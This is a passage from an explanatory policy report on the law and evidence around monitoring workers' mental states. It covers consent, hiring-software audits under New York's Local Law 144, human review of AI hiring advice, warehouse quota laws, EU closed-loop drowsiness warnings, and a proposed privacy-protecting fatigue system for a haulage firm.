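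Some scholars want the law to depend less on the type of signal. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri have proposed the term "mental data" for information from which someone can infer a person's mental state. According to *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring*, they count brain data or records of behaviour as mental data when someone uses them to infer a mental state. Under this approach, an employer that inferred stress would face the same rules whether it used EEG, a webcam, chat messages or the way a courier rides.

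Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics, argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what others infer about them, and have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". For high-risk inferences, an organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. The seller of the webcam score would need evidence that it measures attention, and the employer would need to explain why attention matters if the work is good.

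The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law should focus on how organisations use data and what harm could follow, rather than on the nature of the data. This approach would treat the headband's alarm in the cab and the supervisor's bonus list differently, even though the readings are identical.

*The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* proposes narrower rules. They would allow neurotechnology at work only for exceptional safety purposes, such as monitoring fatigue in dangerous jobs. Employers could use data on workers' physical states only to prevent accidents, which would close the gap that Sosa Navarro describes. They could not use neural data to estimate workers' cognitive abilities and compare their efficiency or resilience. But this last ban would again depend on the type of signal, so an employer could still make the same comparison using webcam footage.

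The main objection to regulating every inference about a worker's mental state is that almost any record can support one. A late email, a skipped lunch or a short reply might suggest that someone is unhappy. Restricting all these records would cover most of the data an office produces, so the law would have to restrict the inference itself.

Employers could get around that kind of law by having the software report only what workers do and leaving a person to infer how they feel. The delivery app might report 12 hard brakes and leave a dispatcher to conclude that the courier is stressed. A wrong guess could still harm the courier, but he could explain that he braked for a child in the road.

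The European Parliament wants to ban the processing of data about workers' neurological states. Without a safety exception, such a broad ban could also prohibit useful tools, such as the alarm that wakes the mine driver. An exception that barred employers from reusing the data would allow the alarm but stop the supervisor from using its data to decide the driver's bonus.

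## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Most safeguards work only if employers obey them. For example, a rule against reusing fatigue data protects a driver only if his employer follows it or has no data to reuse. Researchers have measured how well a safeguard works in practice in only a few cases, and the best measurements come from hiring software and warehouse quotas. These are more useful for understanding how safeguards fail than for predicting how well the same safeguards would protect a call-centre agent who is given an empathy score.

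### Asking workers to agree

Consent should protect workers by letting them refuse. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) studied what prevents this in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* They asked 15 people from ten organisations to imagine that their employer had introduced a wellbeing app called Amellio. The app would collect data from a worker's computer and a wearable sensor, then show the worker what it inferred about their wellbeing. Using it would be voluntary, though managers would encourage it. The participants included managers, people who build AI and a union organiser.

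In six small sessions, the participants discussed whether the app's consent screen and each of three possible improvements would make consent freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The improvements were a clearer screen with a separate choice for each kind of data, a meeting with the worker's manager and one of the app's developers, and a law on employees' health data.

The new screen made consent more specific but did little to make refusal easier, because employers still controlled workers' pay and, for many Americans, their health insurance. The meeting could even make refusal harder. One participant described it as "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who is autistic, would not raise any concern that might reveal their autism to a manager.

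Participants wanted a guarantee that nobody would suffer for refusing, and one wanted to stop managers from knowing who had signed up. For a wellbeing app, an employer could have an outside provider hold the list, but this wouldn't work for cameras in lorries, because anybody can see which cabs don't have one. The same participant suggested that an employer who cares about health could give each worker $500 for a gadget or a gym, without asking what they bought.

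The study concerned an imaginary app, and its participants were highly educated and mostly worked in technology, so it can't show how many workers feel unable to refuse or whether any of the improvements would help. An employer could measure the pressure to accept a tool by offering it at some sites where managers can see who refuses and at similar sites where they can't. If many more people accept when managers can see, much of that consent is due to pressure.

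### Notices and audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote must publish the results of a yearly independent audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare groups' chances of selection. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.76. American regulators often look more closely at ratios below 0.8, but the city's law sets no minimum.

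A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they and the researchers found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers, notices from 13, and both from 11.

These figures cannot give a rate of non-compliance, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Software falls outside the law if, for example, managers give its score no more weight than any other factor. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and an outsider can't tell which of them are right.

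The audits that employers published had mostly good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, since a published ratio could help someone sue them. *Null Compliance* reports that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports, which covered 116 audits.

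Enforcement did little to fix this. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller examined the city agency's work up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency. The agency has since promised improvements. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff, and a new commissioner whose focus includes algorithmic decisions, so compliance may have improved.

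Even perfect compliance would not protect workers from an inaccurate emotion score, because the audits compare results across groups without checking whether those results are right. Software that gave everyone a random empathy score would have impact ratios close to 1. The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not reveal that a tool gives lower scores to people with depression.

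At least one employer changed its behaviour because of the law. It told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had decided not to use it for jobs in New York.

### Putting a person in charge

The largest experiment on human review gives little support for relying on it to catch the software's mistakes before they hurt anyone. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust, and the professionals earned more if they chose those who had done well.

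A third of the professionals decided alone, a third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

The professionals followed the AI's advice in about 55 per cent of cases and overruled it in the rest, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias, but nationality bias remained, partly because people preferred applicants from their own country. Improving the software therefore did more good than having people review discriminatory software.

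In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The choices were artificial and the sums of money small, so the exact results may not apply to managers who know the worker. But managers also have more reason to please the company than anonymous volunteers.

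Other studies found larger effects in both directions. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without the AI chose both groups equally often. Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of fairness between men and women, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored 0.699 at best. Shortlists that recruiters picked from them scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the recommendations and searched by hand. The fairest results came from recruiters who worked through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. One possible reason is that they could look for people the AI had missed, while the professionals in the European experiment could only pick one of two candidates.

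Overruling software can also make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who overrode a hiring test's advice more often tended to hire worse employees. How often reviewers disagree with the software is therefore a poor measure of whether human review works. The paper argues that human reviewers are a weak safeguard unless they have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

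Time is the easiest of these to check. If a team leader has to review 30 disputed call scores a day and each call lasts ten minutes, she needs five hours just to listen. If her employer gives her one hour, she will approve most of the scores without hearing the calls. Authority means that she can change a score without asking whoever bought the software, and that her bonus doesn't depend on agreeing with the score. The information she needs is the recording, the reasons for the score, the tool's known error rate and the agent's own account. In the Amsterdam case, Uber could not show that its reviewers had even spoken to the drivers.

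An employer could test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately wrong scores to their work each month and counting how many they correct. If they correct only two out of 20, the review gives workers little protection.

Even a well-equipped reviewer can't verify an inferred mental state, so she should set the score aside and decide whether the agent did something wrong on the call.

People still want a human involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between hypothetical profiles. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a profile in which a person decided after hearing the AI's suggestions than one in which the AI decided alone. A right to appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit each had a smaller effect. Having a person decide may feel more respectful, which has some value, but job seekers' preference for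 it isn't evidence that it catches errors.

### Giving workers a say

Workers who help design a system can object to a bad target before it hurts anyone, and they know things about the job that a supplier doesn't. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports the experiment that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, which tested this idea with a simulated management system in three German manufacturing firms. Changing the system's design affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how it should work and agreed on a design.

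The participants believed that the design they had agreed on would keep the productivity gains and improve the work. This is encouraging, but it is their judgement about a simulation, not a change measured after months of real work. Aloisi and De Stefano make a stronger claim, that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people and in other industries and countries.

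Giving workers a say doesn't necessarily reduce monitoring either. Burdin and his co-authors compared European workplaces just above and just below the size thresholds at which rules on employee representation take effect. These workplaces should be similar in most other ways, so a difference between them probably comes from the representation. The researchers found that representation increased the use of digital monitoring. Representatives may make staff more willing to accept monitoring by winning limits on how managers use it, though the finding doesn't show whether they win such limits.

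Consultation fails most obviously when it leaves out the people under surveillance. In the OECD's survey of managers, managers at 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers, but according to TUAC these firms mostly consulted other managers. Consultation also fails when it starts after the employer has signed the contract. German works councils' power to block monitoring equipment helps because it gives employers a reason to seek agreement early.

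### Limiting the pace

Some laws restrict work quotas without restricting monitoring. California's 2021 warehouse quota law requires employers to give workers a written description of any quota, including how many tasks they must do per hour and what discipline they could face for missing it. The law also bans quotas that leave no time for breaks or using the toilet. It covers warehouses with at least 100 workers and warehousing companies with more than 1,000 in the state.

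The law has been enforced, but slowly. CalMatters (2024) reports that it covers more than 1,100 workplaces and the Labor Commissioner's office received 168 complaints in 2022. By June 2024, the office's staff had made nearly 100 visits, so they had reached at most about one in 11 of these workplaces. They had also warned some employers to correct their quotas and cited four employers besides Amazon.

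The Amazon case was the largest of these. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) announced penalties of $5,901,700 over two warehouses east of Los Angeles. The commissioner's office said Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. The commissioner called Amazon's practice of comparing workers with their colleagues "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reported that Amazon had appealed. The outcome does not appear to be public.

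New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30 per cent above the industry average, so inspectors don't have to wait for a frightened worker to complain. But no published study appears to have measured whether any quota law has reduced injuries, so the evidence shows only that a state can enforce one.

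A written quota helps a packer because she can count her boxes. If a call centre told an agent in writing that a sentiment score below 60 would cost her £100, she would know the stakes, but she couldn't track her progress towards 60 because she doesn't know what raises the score.

### Keeping the data in the vehicle

An employer can't punish a driver with data it never receives, and EU law already restricts access to data from driver warning systems. A 2019 vehicle safety regulation has required all new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. These systems must work as a closed loop, in which a sensor, such as a camera or steering monitor, sends its signal to a processor in the vehicle that decides whether the driver needs a warning and sounds it. The system may keep only the data it needs for this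 purpose and must delete it immediately after processing. Nobody else may have access to it.

This protects drivers better than a promise about how managers will behave. It also lets a manufacturer sell the safety benefit without creating a record that a future owner, insurer or employer might want.

The closed loop works because it processes data on the device and also restricts who gets the result. With on-device processing alone, the score can still reach the driver's boss, as SmartCap's does.

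The closed-loop rule covers only the equipment that manufacturers must build in, so a haulage firm can mount a second camera beside the first and upload the footage. A driver can also ignore a warning that nobody else hears. Deleting the data destroys evidence that a driver might need after a crash and that researchers would need to count false alarms. No trial appears to have compared closed-loop warnings with ones that a manager also receives, so it is unknown how many lives the extra alert might save or how many drivers would cover the camera because of it.

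### Proof before use

Several of these safeguards would matter less if employers could use only tools that work. Even a small test can show that a tool works poorly, as Kaur and colleagues' one-day office study did.

Vehicle law again offers a model. Before a manufacturer can sell a drowsiness warning in Europe, it has to test the system on people whose sleepiness is rated on a nine-point scale. Under an equivalent rule for workplaces, a tester the supplier doesn't control would have to test the system in the kind of job where it will be used, and report the rate of false positives as well as the overall accuracy. The tester would also need to report errors separately for people with different accents, disabilities and skin colours. Because an update can change how software behaves, each major version would need a new test.

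The employer should also have to say what the score is supposed to improve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works through an example in which software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 per cent "fit". Under the paper's framework, the employer should write down the purpose, the risks and the outcomes it will measure, such as how well the people it hires go on to perform. A call centre might measure whether customers' problems stay solved. If agents with high empathy scores do no better on that measure, the employer has little reason to collect the scores.

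Testing has limits because suppliers will look for the easiest test the rules allow, and a tool that passes can still do harm if a bad employer uses it.

### Do bans change what suppliers sell?

Nobody has published a measure of how far employers obey the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work. The lack of fines doesn't show whether they comply, for the reasons given earlier. The longest record of a comparable ban comes from the United States, where private employers largely stopped screening applicants with polygraphs after the 1988 law. But in 1990 the congressional research office that had criticised polygraphs reported that employers were increasingly interested in written "integrity" tests, and it couldn't establish whether those predicted dishonesty either.

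Some suppliers withdrew emotion products well before the EU's ban. HireVue, an American seller of video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, after the privacy group EPIC complained to a federal regulator. It continued to analyse what applicants said. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would remove emotion detection from its face analysis service, which Rhue had tested, and cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. Criticism can change what companies sell even without a ban, but smaller suppliers with less of a reputation to lose may not respond in the same way.

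There is no public count of the products that suppliers withdrew or renamed after February 2025. An emotion feature in meeting software is easy to rename and much harder to notice than a polygraph, so a ban on such features needs more active inspection than a ban on polygraphs.

Inspectors could test call-scoring software without waiting for a complaint. They could buy a product and have an actor read the same script twice, once warmly and once angrily. If the score changed, the software must be using the sound of the actor's voice, since the words were the same. The test is cheap, and a union could run it too.

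### A fatigue tool for a haulage firm

Suppose a firm with 200 lorry drivers wants to stop them from falling asleep at the wheel. Nobody has tested the following design as a whole, but each part responds to a failure described above.

The firm uses a camera that measures eyelid closure instead of a headband, because the camera collects no neural data and a driver can understand what it measures. A processor in the cab analyses the images and warns the driver. If he shows severe signs of drowsiness again within ten minutes and hasn't stopped, the system sends a stop request to a duty safety officer, who has no say over pay, shifts or promotion. She rings him, finds him somewhere safe to park and rearranges his delivery.

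| Information | Who sees it | When the system deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera images | Nobody | Within seconds |
| The 30 seconds around a stop request | The driver only | When he next parks, unless he saves the clip to dispute the request |
| Warnings in the cab | The driver only | At the end of the shift |
| Stop request, with the lorry's location | The driver and the duty safety officer | After seven days |
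| Number of warnings by route and hour, without names and for at least 20 drivers together | Managers and the drivers' elected representatives | After a year |

The last row lets the firm fix what makes people tired. If warnings cluster on one overnight route, managers can change the timetable without knowing who was driving.

Keeping most warnings in the cab also makes the officer's job possible. Each driver's eight-hour shift has 48 ten-minute periods, which comes to 9,600 a day across the fleet. If the camera wrongly flags one in 200 periods when the driver is alert, it gives about 48 false warnings a day, or roughly one per driver every four shifts. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take the officer eight hours. If only one in ten leads to a stop request, she makes about five unnecessary calls a day and has time to listen to the driver on each.

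The firm may not discipline or dismiss drivers, cut their pay, give them worse routes or take away their night shifts because of a warning or stop request. It also may not rank drivers by warnings, pass the data to an insurer or use it to guess at anyone's health. It pays drivers for the time they spend parked and doesn't count the delay against them, since a driver who loses money by stopping has a reason to keep going.

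If a driver refuses to stop after the officer has told him to park, the firm may discipline him for driving on, because that is something he did and the call log and the lorry's location can prove it. It may never discipline him for the reading itself. Before it disciplines him, the firm must hear his side, and a saved clip might show that he was squinting into the sun.

With this design, no manager sees every driver's warnings, so none can notice from them that someone might have untreated sleep apnoea. The firm can make up for this by offering every driver regular screening with an occupational doctor, who tells the firm only whether the driver is fit to drive. Screening costs more than monitoring the warnings, but it also finds people whose eyelids show no sign of a problem.

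Either the safety manager or the drivers' representatives can alone suspend the system across the fleet. A driver can switch off a faulty camera after parking and reporting the fault. Every three months, an outside tester measures the rate of false warnings, using drivers who volunteer to have some shifts recorded. The tester recruits them and keeps the recordings, so the firm never learns who agreed. If the rate rises above one period in 200, the system is shut down until the supplier fixes it. The tester must also check each software update before it goes live.

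The firm installs the cameras at half its depots first and, for a year, compares crashes and near misses there with those at the other depots. Two hundred lorries probably have too few crashes to give a clear answer, so the firm should pool its results with other firms using the same design. The agreement with the drivers runs for two years, after which the cameras come out unless both sides renew it.
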